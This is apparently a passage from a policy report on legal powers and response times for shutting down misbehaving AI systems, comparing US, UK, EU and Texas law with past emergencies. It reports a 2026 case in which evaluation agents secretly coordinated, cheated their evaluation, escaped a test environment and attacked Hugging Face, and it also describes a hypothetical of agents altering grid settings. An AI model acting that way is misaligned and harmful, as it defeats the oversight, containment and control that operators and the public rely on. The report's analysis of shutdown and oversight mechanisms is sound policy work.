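CISA began more cautiously in the Ivanti case. Attackers were exploiting flaws in Ivanti's virtual private network (VPN) products, which let staff connect to their employer's network remotely. On 19 January 2024, CISA told agencies to apply a temporary fix by the end of 22 January. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* (2024) ordered them to disconnect the products by 11:59 p.m. on Friday 2 February, about two days later.

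SC Media's *Federal agencies have until Feb 3 to disconnect Ivanti VPNs* (2024) reported that to reconnect a device, an agency had to export its settings, reset it to factory condition and rebuild it according to Ivanti's instructions. Meanwhile, agencies had to isolate any connected systems as far as possible and keep searching those systems for intruders.

In the 12 days between the two orders, hackers used an Ivanti device to get into a CISA system that held security information about chemical plants. The intrusion took place between 23 and 26 January, and CISA said it found no evidence that the hackers had stolen data. An immediate disconnection order on 19 January might have prevented the intrusion, but it would have interrupted remote work at every agency that relied on the products.

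There seem to be no published figures on how many agencies met either deadline. The agencies had a legal duty to comply, but CISA cannot fine an agency that is late. CISA relies on the agencies' reports and on pressure from the White House budget office, which oversees federal information security.

The main limit on these directives is that they do not bind private operators, although many companies follow them voluntarily. Companies that hold government data are a partial exception. During the Ivanti case, FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, told providers that the directive covered those maintaining federal information (*Supplemental Direction v2*, 2024). A cloud company might therefore have to disconnect equipment that serves an agency, but CISA could not use the same directive to make it disconnect an electricity company.

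### The powers at 02:05

CISA's trigger fits the first minutes of the test case well because it requires only a reasonable suspicion. The British emergency regulations also fit if ministers expect serious disruption to the energy supply. Both powers would still be available if the supplier's engineers found at 03:00 that a bad update was responsible, whereas a power that depended on a "malicious act" would not.

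Australia's emergency powers now cover accidents as well, but the Minister would have to establish more facts. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the country's main eastern grid, can already direct electricity companies to keep the system secure, including by disconnecting equipment, so the Minister would need a reason to think that these powers were not enough. To issue an action direction, the Minister would also have to find that the company concerned was unwilling or unable to respond properly. Of forty companies, some would probably have cut the link already, some would be trying to, and a few might be unreachable.

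An information-gathering direction might be more useful in the first hour. It could require the AI supplier to say which companies its agents were affecting and whether it had changed anything overnight. The Minister would not have to show that the supplier was refusing to act. The supplier would have to be a "relevant entity" for the infrastructure, which includes a company that manages some aspect of it. An agent that adjusts protection settings arguably does that, so the Australian government has a better argument that its powers cover the supplier than the US Energy Secretary has under section 215A.

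If the agents were locking engineers out, Australian officials might want the Signals Directorate to intervene. They would then have to show that this was a cyber security incident, which again raises the question of whether an agent with a valid login was acting without authority. They could argue that the supplier had permission to run the agents but not to alter those settings, though nobody has tested this argument in court.

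British regulations could bind the forty companies, the supplier's British staff and any data centre in the country. But unless a draft already existed, officials would have to word a criminal offence while the settings were changing. The proposed directions would be simpler to issue, if they were in force and the supplier fell within the rules.

The emergency would meet the conditions for a CISA directive, but the directive would bind almost none of the forty companies. CISA could order federal agencies to disconnect the same supplier's agents from their own systems, and could warn everyone else. If the forty companies included a federal body such as the Bonneville Power Administration or the Tennessee Valley Authority, a directive would probably bind it. The private companies could ignore CISA, although a public order for federal agencies to disconnect would give them a strong reason to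 do the same.

The supplier's second data centre, in another country, would be hard for any of these governments to reach. A government might threaten the supplier's local business, or ask the other country to act. Making the electricity companies block traffic from that data centre would usually be quicker.

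## Powers to shut down AI systems and data centres

At the end of November 2026, neither the US nor the British government had a specific statutory power to shut down a dangerous AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act would create one in the United States, but it is still with a House committee. British ministers rejected a similar proposal and chose a power to gather information instead. The European Commission can already make a company withdraw an AI model, but the procedure suits cases where it has weeks to investigate. In Texas, electricity companies can cut off a new data centre quickly, but only when the grid is short of power.

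### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security would use the power through the Director of CISA, whose emergency directives currently bind only federal bodies.

An order could go only to a "covered entity". In the text drafted for the U.S. House of Representatives on 13 July, a company has to meet three conditions:

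- It operates a covered AI system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It exempts companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. CISA would have to update these definitions by rule every year, so the thresholds could change without a new Act.

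The trigger is a "covered incident", which can take any of four forms:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- Concealment, by the system, of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
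- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Loss of control is by far the broadest of these. The bill's examples include an AI system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure and altering "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation. The definition requires neither malice nor damage. Read literally, it might cover a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking. The main protection against overuse is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

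Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Unlike section 215A, the bill makes no exception for urgency, but two phone calls would probably meet this requirement, since neither official has to agree.

The Secretary could order a company to shut the system down completely, or to suspend only one account, user or pattern of use. When CISA writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, it would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The emergency power does not repeat that instruction, so an official acting in an emergency would have only the word "proportionate" as a prompt to ask who depends on the model.

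A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. It would also have to warn users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. It would have to do these things "as soon as practicable", but the bill sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, so the Secretary would need to put one in the order.

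If the company asked for reconsideration within the 48-hour window, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of its issue, though that court cancelled the first Campbell coal plant order more than a year after the Secretary issued it. A grid security order lapses after 15 days unless the Secretary renews it, but an AI shutdown order would have no expiry date. The bill also has no procedure for deciding when the company may switch the model back on.

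The maximum penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other breaches. One day's penalty at that rate is about two weeks' AI revenue for the smallest company the bill covers. CISA could impose the penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Attorney General could act sooner by asking a federal court to intervene, even if the violation were only "about to occur".

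### The bill and the Hugging Face attack

The bill's sponsors cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the text fits that attack badly.

The biggest obstacle to using the power is the bill's exclusion of "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its flaws, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once OpenAI's agents left that environment, because nobody was testing anything on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still taking part in an evaluation when they attacked. Tom's Hardware therefore seems right to conclude that the power would probably not apply, though a court could disagree.

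Other incidents would raise the same problem. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at a software company, describes Anthropic models that reached live systems during tests because a misconfiguration left the supposedly isolated test environment connected to the internet. Congress could close the gap by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

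The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred", so imminent danger is not enough. If the testing exclusion did not apply, the Hugging Face incident might have met this requirement before anyone broke into anything. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that around 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. The secret exchange might itself have counted as a loss of control. The requirement would be a bigger obstacle if researchers found a dangerous flaw in a widely used model that had not yet misbehaved. CISA could warn the developer, but it could not order a shutdown.

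The 15-day reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, and the agents' messages went unnoticed for days, according to Mondaq. The company might not have to report at all, because the testing exclusion is part of the definition of a covered incident. The Secretary could act on a call from the victim without waiting for the company's report. Even so, the deadline is long compared with the British bill's, which would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025).

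OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year, so it would pass the revenue test. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a model that OpenAI had not released. A covered company must offer "such technology" to others and earn its revenue from it. If "such technology" means the company's large AI systems in general, the bill covers its unreleased models too. If it means the particular model that misbehaved, the Secretary could not make an order about an unreleased model, because that model has no customers or revenue. This second reading would exclude new models that companies are testing before sale, when nobody yet knows how they will behave.

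A start-up that had spent $1 billion on training but sold nothing would not be covered under either reading. CISA could add such companies in its annual rules, but not during an emergency. The bill requires it to consider companies whose work could advance AI capabilities in cybersecurity or weapons.

### Britain's "last-resort" amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a British equivalent as New Clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs sponsored it with him. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

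NC12 would not have let a minister switch anything off immediately. It would have allowed the government to make regulations, and the regulations could then have given the Secretary of State the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) sets out three things that the Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe:

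1. One or more of the network and information systems that the bill protects had suffered a security or operational compromise.
2. An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not it acted autonomously.
3. The compromise posed a "catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to the country's security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could have acted before the worst harm happened and without proving who or what was responsible, but only if the compromise already existed.

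NC12 would have required more preparation than the US bill. Data centre operators would have had to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, provide a secure channel for the minister's order, and hold regular drills to check that they could receive the order and carry it out. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The US bill requires a technical capability to shut down but does not require a secure channel or drills.

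The Secretary of State would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days of an order, and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Under a second set of powers, officials could have closed premises or turned off systems themselves if an operator broke the preparation rules or seemed about to. The operator could then have asked the High Court to confirm, change or cancel those measures, or to award compensation. The clause provides no equivalent right against a shutdown order, although an operator could probably have sought ordinary judicial review.

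Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that operators would get as much notice as possible of a shutdown. However, the proposal's text requires only written notice of "the action taken", which the operator could receive after its servers had been shut down.

NC12 also covered less than its supporters claimed. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said it would help if the government believed that someone was developing "super-intelligent AI" in Britain. But it applied only to AI systems that were available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services, and that had contributed to a compromise. A secret model still in training would meet neither condition. NC12 would also not cover agents in an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, unless the developer already offered the same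 system to customers. It mentions superintelligence only as a subject for the government's six-monthly reports on what might cause an AI emergency.

### What became of the British proposals

In February 2026, a minister opposed amendments on reporting AI incidents because the bill was "technology-agnostic", and the MP concerned withdrew the proposal (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*). The UK House of Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, alongside many other amendments. That day, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a call for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The bill went to the House of Lords without NC12.

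In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea of an emergency shutdown power. According to TechRadar, the government rejected it, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair point about foreign models, but it does not explain why a minister should be unable to stop an AI system in a British data centre. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported the view that British firms would also have to rely less on foreign technology.

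The government then moved closer to its critics' position. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It also asked how the country should respond to incidents involving autonomous agents and learn from near misses. A week later it tabled an amendment meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* adds that regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

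Commentators disagree about the scope of this clause. Smith (2026) claims in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller describes a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Neither describes a power to switch off an AI system. The two accounts may be compatible, because a power can apply to many companies and still permit little more than inspection.

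When MPs debated the clause in late November, Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, says that one of them tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. The bill would not require the company to report this, since no incident followed. Officials would need reports of such near misses to get early warning of a failure like the test case.

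None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026:

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| NC12, last-resort shutdown powers | Debated in the Commons on 16 June; not added to the bill |
| Lord Clement-Jones's shutdown amendment | Rejected by the government; not in the bill |
| The government's October clause on AI | Added by the Lords; pending, with the bill due back there on 7 December |
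| National-security directions | In the bill since its introduction; pending, and would need further regulations |

IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming" at about the start of December.

If the bill passes, the national-security direction will be the closest thing to a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. It does not mention AI, but ministers could use it to make a regulated company isolate a risky network or stop running a particular system. The bill leaves out data centres below its size thresholds, but UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal from Baroness Kidron to cover some of them if Ofcom thought an incident at one could seriously affect the economy or daily life. Her reasoning also applies to emergency shutdown, because a small data centre can run software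 that controls a large part of the grid.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies often build products on. Under Article 93, which has applied since August 2026, the Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

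In a typical case, the Commission's AI Office would first ask the provider for documents. If the documents leave doubts about compliance, or if the office suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states. The Commission can then open a "structured dialogue" in which the provider may offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. If that fails, it would ask the provider to take measures.

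The Commission can request a withdrawal if this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not expressly require it to complete every earlier stage first, so in principle it could skip some. The provider normally has at least 10 working days to give its views before the Commission adopts a measure. If the matter is urgent, the Commission can act without hearing the provider first, but must do so as soon as possible afterwards. The Act therefore allows urgent requests, but it has no emergency procedure for making them and sets no deadline in hours.

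These features come from the EU's rules on unsafe products. A regulator that finds a dangerous toaster usually has a few days to stop shops selling it and recall those already sold. Recalling a model that runs on the provider's own servers would presumably mean ending customers' access. If people have already downloaded a model, the Commission could stop further distribution but would have no practical way to retrieve the copies.

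Article 93 of the Act gives the Commission a way to remove a model from the market, but the process is slow. TechRadar overlooks this power when it praises the Act for requiring continuous testing and monitoring instead of a "red button", though its description is accurate for Article 55, which it cites.

The Act also has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in electricity supply. A company that uses such a system and has reason to think it presents a risk must suspend its use. This duty does not yet apply to electricity companies, but it would suit the test case much better than a request from Brussels because it falls on the people in the control room.

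### Disconnecting data centres in Texas

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, mainly because the state feared that electricity demand from new data centres would cause another shortage like the one in February 2021. The law applies to customers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts, though the state's Public Utility Commission may set a lower threshold. It gives ERCOT (the grid operator) and local electricity companies two ways to reduce that demand in an emergency.

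ERCOT can, after reasonable notice, have a large customer switch to its own backup generators or use less electricity before ordinary customers lose power. If ERCOT still has to order load shedding, the electricity company can cut the large customer's supply. For large customers that connected after the end of 2025, the company must have a procedure for doing this and any equipment needed. Some critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.

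In both cases the trigger is a shortage of power, regardless of what the computers are doing. Under this law, ERCOT would have no authority to disconnect a data centre running a model that was attacking hospitals if the grid had plenty of generation.

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid might not stop the AI system running there. When the grid supply fails, batteries usually keep the computers running until diesel generators start, and many data centres store enough fuel for a day or more. This still achieves the aim of Senate Bill 6, because the data centre stops drawing power that homes need. An official trying to stop an AI system would have to get the generators switched off too, and the law gives no authority to order that. The company might also move the work to another data centre within minutes.

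Senate Bill 6 is still a useful precedent for designing a shutdown law. Before new customers connect, Texas makes them accept equipment that can disconnect them, so nobody has to install a switch during an emergency. NC12 would have done something similar for AI data centres in Britain.

### When the AI runs in another country

A government that wants to stop an AI system abroad has to find someone within its reach who can do so. NC12 and Senate Bill 6 both concern buildings, so their practical effect ends at the border. Miotti likewise argued for NC12 on the grounds that Britain should be able to "pull the plug" on threats "on its soil".

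The US bill binds the company rather than the data centre. An engineer in California can stop a model running on servers in Ireland, so an order to a US company could take effect abroad without action by foreign officials. Whether the order would legally apply there is less certain, because US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise.

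Microsoft relied on that presumption when it challenged a warrant for emails that it stored in Dublin. It won in a federal appeals court in 2016, but in 2018 Congress changed the law so that American providers had to hand over data wherever they kept it. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent provision for shutdown orders, although one more sentence in the bill would settle whether they apply abroad. The bill lets CISA investigate outside the United States, "consistent with applicable law", and a court might infer that Congress had considered foreign activity and authorised only investigation.

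The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based, and providers from outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. The Commission could therefore end a foreign provider's service to EU customers, but the provider's servers would keep running for customers elsewhere.

All of these approaches depend on the company having staff, assets or important customers in the country. A foreign supplier without them could ignore an order and any resulting fine. Even a cooperative supplier could face conflicting instructions if hospitals or electricity companies in the host country used the same service. Governments could agree in advance whose order prevails. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for an international agreement on AI and wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to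 IT Pro. One of his proposed principles is that people can tell when AI "is going wrong and step in". As reported, the principle does not establish which country's officials may step in when a system used in one country runs on servers in another.

### The test case under each law

If Congress had enacted H.R. 9917, its trigger would fit the test case better than section 215A's. At 02:05 the agents have already altered safety-related settings without authorisation, in critical infrastructure, outside any test. An order would be valid whether the cause turned out to be an attack or a faulty update. A proportionate order might require the supplier to suspend its service to the forty companies while leaving its other customers connected. The same command could cover both data centres if the supplier controlled them centrally.

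The supplier may be too small, however. A firm that specialises in grid software could easily earn less than $500 million a year from AI. If it had built its agents on a large developer's model, the Secretary could order that developer to suspend the supplier's account. This would stop the agents, wherever they ran, if they had to contact the developer's servers for each decision, but not if they ran on a downloaded copy of the model in the electricity companies' own control centres. An official would therefore need to know whether the agents depended on the developer's servers before choosing whom to call.

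In Britain, NC12 and the regulations under it would have allowed a minister to act if one of the two data centres were in the country. The altered settings look like an operational compromise, and failures at several electricity companies could plausibly cause large-scale disruption. The minister could have ordered the data centre to stop only the agents, without affecting its other customers. But many AI services automatically send requests to another data centre when one stops responding. If this service did so, the foreign data centre would take over and the agents would keep changing settings. Without NC12, British officials would do better to direct the electricity companies under section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989. The government's October clause might help them find out later what had gone wrong.

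The European Commission would probably not act that night. Its power would be more useful the following week, if the supplier wanted to restart the service and nobody yet knew why the agents had failed. The Commission could then ask the developer of the underlying model to restrict it until it was safe, provided the fault lay in the model rather than in how the supplier had used it.

Senate Bill 6 would not help at 02:05, because there is no power shortage yet. By 02:40, the local electricity company could lawfully cut power to the supplier's US data centre if it was a large, recently connected site in Texas and the faulty settings had disconnected enough lines and power plants for ERCOT to start load shedding. But the data centre's backup generators would start, and the agents would keep changing settings during the shortage.

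## How long a decision to disconnect takes

An official with clear legal authority can still act too late. On 11 September 2001, within minutes of hearing about a third crash, the US aviation authority decided to land every civilian aircraft, but landing them took about two and a half hours. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken into another company's systems. In the test case, the forty electricity companies could plausibly cut their links to the AI supplier in about half an hour, but an order that had to wait for the President might arrive after the failure had reached all of them.

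### The five parts of decision time

Decision time is the sum of five parts, counted from the first sign of failure:

- **Detection** ends when a person or a monitoring tool notices that something is wrong.
- **Confirmation** ends when people know enough to act, which includes knowing which system to disconnect.
- **Decision** ends when someone with authority gives the order.
- **Transmission** ends when the order reaches everyone who has to carry it out.
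- **Execution** ends when the disconnection is complete.

Shortening one stage of the process may make little difference to the total time. Suppose an organisation takes eight days to notice a failure and five hours to do everything else. If a new law cut the five hours to one, the total would fall by only 2%. CISA's quick order in the SolarWinds case had the same limitation.

Shortening one part of the process can also lengthen another. An official who skips confirmation may send the order to the wrong company, or make it so vague that the recipient has to call back with questions. Engineers can avoid this trade-off by settling the difficult questions in advance, which is why automatic load shedding can act within a fraction of a second.

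### Closing US airspace in 2001

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed US airspace in stages. Hijackers flew one plane into the World Trade Center at 08:46 and another at 09:03. FAA staff in New York and Boston first stopped traffic in their own areas. At 09:26 FAA Administrator Jane Garvey gave a spoken order banning take-offs nationwide, and she signed a written version three minutes later, according to AIN (2007), an aviation news publication.

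A third plane hit the Pentagon at 09:37. Staff at the FAA's Command Center, which manages air traffic nationally, learned of it from television at 09:42. Ben Sliney was on his first day as the centre's national operations manager. He then ordered every civilian aircraft to land at the nearest airport, according to an account in the Rutgers Law Review that draws on the 9/11 Commission staff's work. Monte Belger, then the FAA's deputy head, told the 9/11 Commission (2004) that the order went out at 09:45.

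Accounts differ on who gave the orders. Norman Mineta, the Transportation Secretary, testified in 2003 that he gave the landing order, and AIN (2007) credits him with the earlier ban on take-offs. The evidence that Sliney gave the landing order is stronger, because it includes an FAA transcript of that morning's calls.

Legal authority was less of a problem. Federal law let the FAA Administrator issue orders immediately and without notice in an air safety emergency, and pilots in controlled airspace already had to obey air traffic control. Sliney was not the Administrator, so he presumably relied on authority delegated to the agency's operations staff. The law did not require anyone to establish that the crashes were attacks.

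More than 4,500 aircraft were in the air when Sliney gave the order. By 12:16 the airspace was empty except for military and essential emergency flights. Belger calculated that a plane had landed roughly every two seconds. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), citing files in the National Archives, records that the FAA issued its written notice suspending operations at 11:06. Controllers had by then been clearing the sky for more than an hour.

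Landing the aircraft took 151 of the 210 minutes between the first crash and the clearing of the airspace. A faster decision would have started the landings sooner, but they would still have taken about as long.

### Flight 93 and the missing phone call

On the same morning, the FAA badly handled a different decision, whether to request fighter aircraft. Hijackers took over United Airlines Flight 93 at 09:28, and by 09:34 FAA headquarters knew there might be a bomb on board. At 09:36, air traffic staff in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The Command Center told them that people higher up had to make that decision.

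At 09:49 the Command Center was still suggesting that someone at FAA headquarters decide whether to ask the military for help. The plane crashed at 10:03. The military first heard about the hijacking at 10:07, according to the Rutgers Law Review, and nobody at headquarters had asked it for help.

Belger assumed, without checking, that the military's command centre was listening to the FAA's conference line, because it always had been in earlier hijackings. The two organisations had last worked together on a hijacking in 1993, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 17*.

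An authorisation to shoot down hijacked planes reached the air defence staff at about 10:32. They did not pass it on to the pilots over Washington and New York, because they were unsure how the pilots should act on it.

Sliney could order the landings himself and send the order to controllers over lines they used all day. The request for fighters needed approval from headquarters and a connection that nobody had tested that morning. An emergency order under section 215A would be more like the request for fighters, because it would pass from the President to the Energy Secretary and then to companies that have probably never received one.

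### Colonial Pipeline in 2021

Colonial Pipeline's staff shut down the largest US fuel pipeline without waiting for the government or for a diagnosis of the problem. Just before 05:00 on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network and told the control centre's operations supervisor, who ordered a halt to all operations. Staff began the shutdown at about 05:55 and had confirmed by 06:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped, according to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the chief executive's statement to a House committee.

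The shutdown itself therefore took about 15 minutes, in a system with some 260 delivery points. It is unclear when in the preceding 55 minutes the supervisor gave the order, and so how much of that time was spent deciding rather than preparing.

The supervisor did not need permission to shut down the pipeline, because everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to the field staff, may stop work if they believe the safety of the company's systems is at risk. The company phoned the FBI within hours, and CISA joined a call shortly after noon, about six hours after the pipeline stopped.

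Staff saved time by confirming very little. They did not know where the attack had started or how far it had spread, and feared that it would reach the separate network that controls the pipeline. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) records Blount's view that even a "one percent chance" of this justified the shutdown. By the hearing a month later, investigators had found damage only in the office network.

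The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days after the precautionary shutdown. By one senator's count, nearly 16,000 petrol stations had run out of fuel, partly because of panic buying. The company also had to repair computer systems, so the shutdown order was not the only reason for the delay.

The company was slow to detect the attack. The security firm Mandiant traced the first known intrusion to 29 April, eight days before the shutdown. Staff discovered it only because the criminals left a note demanding money, which a malfunctioning AI agent would have no reason to do.

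### The Hugging Face attack in 2026

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. It still did not know when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported.

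OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the company's side of the chronology:

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline; evaluations resume on 7 July |
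| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, but as a customer concerned about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A new alert concerns activity inside OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
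| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the family of research models |
| 29 July | Staff find one more version from that family still running, and shut it down |

Until 20 July, no government could have sent a shutdown order to the right company, because nobody seems to have known that OpenAI was responsible. Hugging Face could still cut off access to its own systems without knowing who the intruder was, just as an electricity company in the test case could cut its link to the AI supplier.

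OpenAI detected some of the behaviour early. Staff investigating the June alert saw agents using an internal service to exchange messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance. Because they had failed to confirm the incident, a faster process on 27 June would only have led them to the same wrong decision sooner. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

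After the alert on 19 July, responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation. In the meantime, the agents extended their access to OpenAI's systems. Earlier in the month, the agents had developed a general way of cheating at the evaluation in less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

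Carrying out the decision was also slow, and the last known version of the model family was still running ten days after the alert. Stopping an AI model requires finding every copy of it, which can be difficult even for the company that built it.

OpenAI compiled this chronology itself, so its account of its own response should be read with some caution. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the research organisation METR and confirmed that the agents had coordinated an attack over several days. But they were studying the agents' behaviour and did not try to check how quickly OpenAI's staff had responded.

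OpenAI has since tried to limit the time it takes to confirm a problem and decide how to respond. Its monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish a false alarm within another 30 minutes, whereas in June the evaluation continued. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

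### The Medicare portal in 2026

The second slow discovery was of access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access reportedly took place on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government reportedly learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

Those two dates are not enough to tell which part of the process was slow. The organisation responsible may have noticed nothing until September, or it may have known for weeks before telling the government. Better monitoring would help in the first case, and a stricter reporting deadline in the second.

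### Comparing the four cases

| Part | US airspace, 2001 | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Hugging Face, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 minutes from the Pentagon crash | 8 days from the first known intrusion | 8 days from the break-in to the alert of 19 July | Unknown |
| Confirmation | Under 3 minutes, including the decision | Minimal | About 5.5 hours, including the decision to stop the evaluation | Unknown |
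| Decision | Included above | Less than an hour; exact time unknown | Included above | Unknown |
| Transmission | Unknown, but probably minutes | Unknown, but less than an hour | Unknown | Unknown; the government learned after 84 days |
| Execution | About 2.5 hours | About 15 minutes | Up to 10 days, to the last known version | Unknown |

These times depend on the starting point. The FAA took 59 minutes to order the landings if the airspace closure is timed from the first crash. The Hugging Face column likewise covers OpenAI's response, because Hugging Face had itself ended the attack within about two days.

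Four cases are too few to establish how long a disconnection normally takes. They are also an unusual selection, because each left a public record of dates. If operators consider a disconnection and decide against it, the public will probably never hear about it. The two fast decisions also involved signals that nobody could overlook and people who were already on duty and trained to carry out the response, although the controllers, who land planes every day, had never landed all of them at once.

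The cases still show that an organisation can make a drastic decision in minutes, but the time this saves may be small compared with the days lost detecting the problem or the hours needed to carry out the decision. None of them gives a time for the situation that matters most here, in which a minister or President orders private companies to disconnect. Section 215A also has no known precedent to measure.

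### Timing the test case

Any timetable for the test case has to rely on guesses. Suppose the agents are misbehaving at five companies at 02:00, and the number of affected companies doubles every 30 minutes. After *t* minutes the number is

5 × 2^(*t*/30), up to a maximum of 40.

The failure reaches 10 companies at 02:30, 20 at 03:00 and all 40 at 03:30. The table compares three ways of cutting the companies' links to the supplier. All times are illustrative.

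| Minutes spent on | Operators act themselves | A minister orders it | The President makes a determination, then the Energy Secretary orders it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Confirmation | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Decision | 5 | 30 | 90 |
| Transmission | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Execution | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **35** | **85** | **165** |
| Finished at | 02:35 | 03:25 | 04:45 |
| Companies affected by then | 11 | 36 | 40 |

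In the first column, the companies that notice the problem cut their own links and warn the others, which immediately do the same. This is optimistic, because a company whose agents are behaving well might want more than a phone call before switching them off. A company acting only for itself would not need the ten minutes for transmission and could finish by 02:25.

The minister's officials need longer to confirm the emergency because they have to gather reports from several companies. They then have to wake and brief the minister and take legal advice. The British Energy Secretary might order a disconnection under section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989.

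The presidential column includes an hour for the written determination and half an hour for the Energy Secretary's order. It assumes officials skip the emergency council and all outside consultation. Both government columns include extra execution time for companies to check that the order is genuine.

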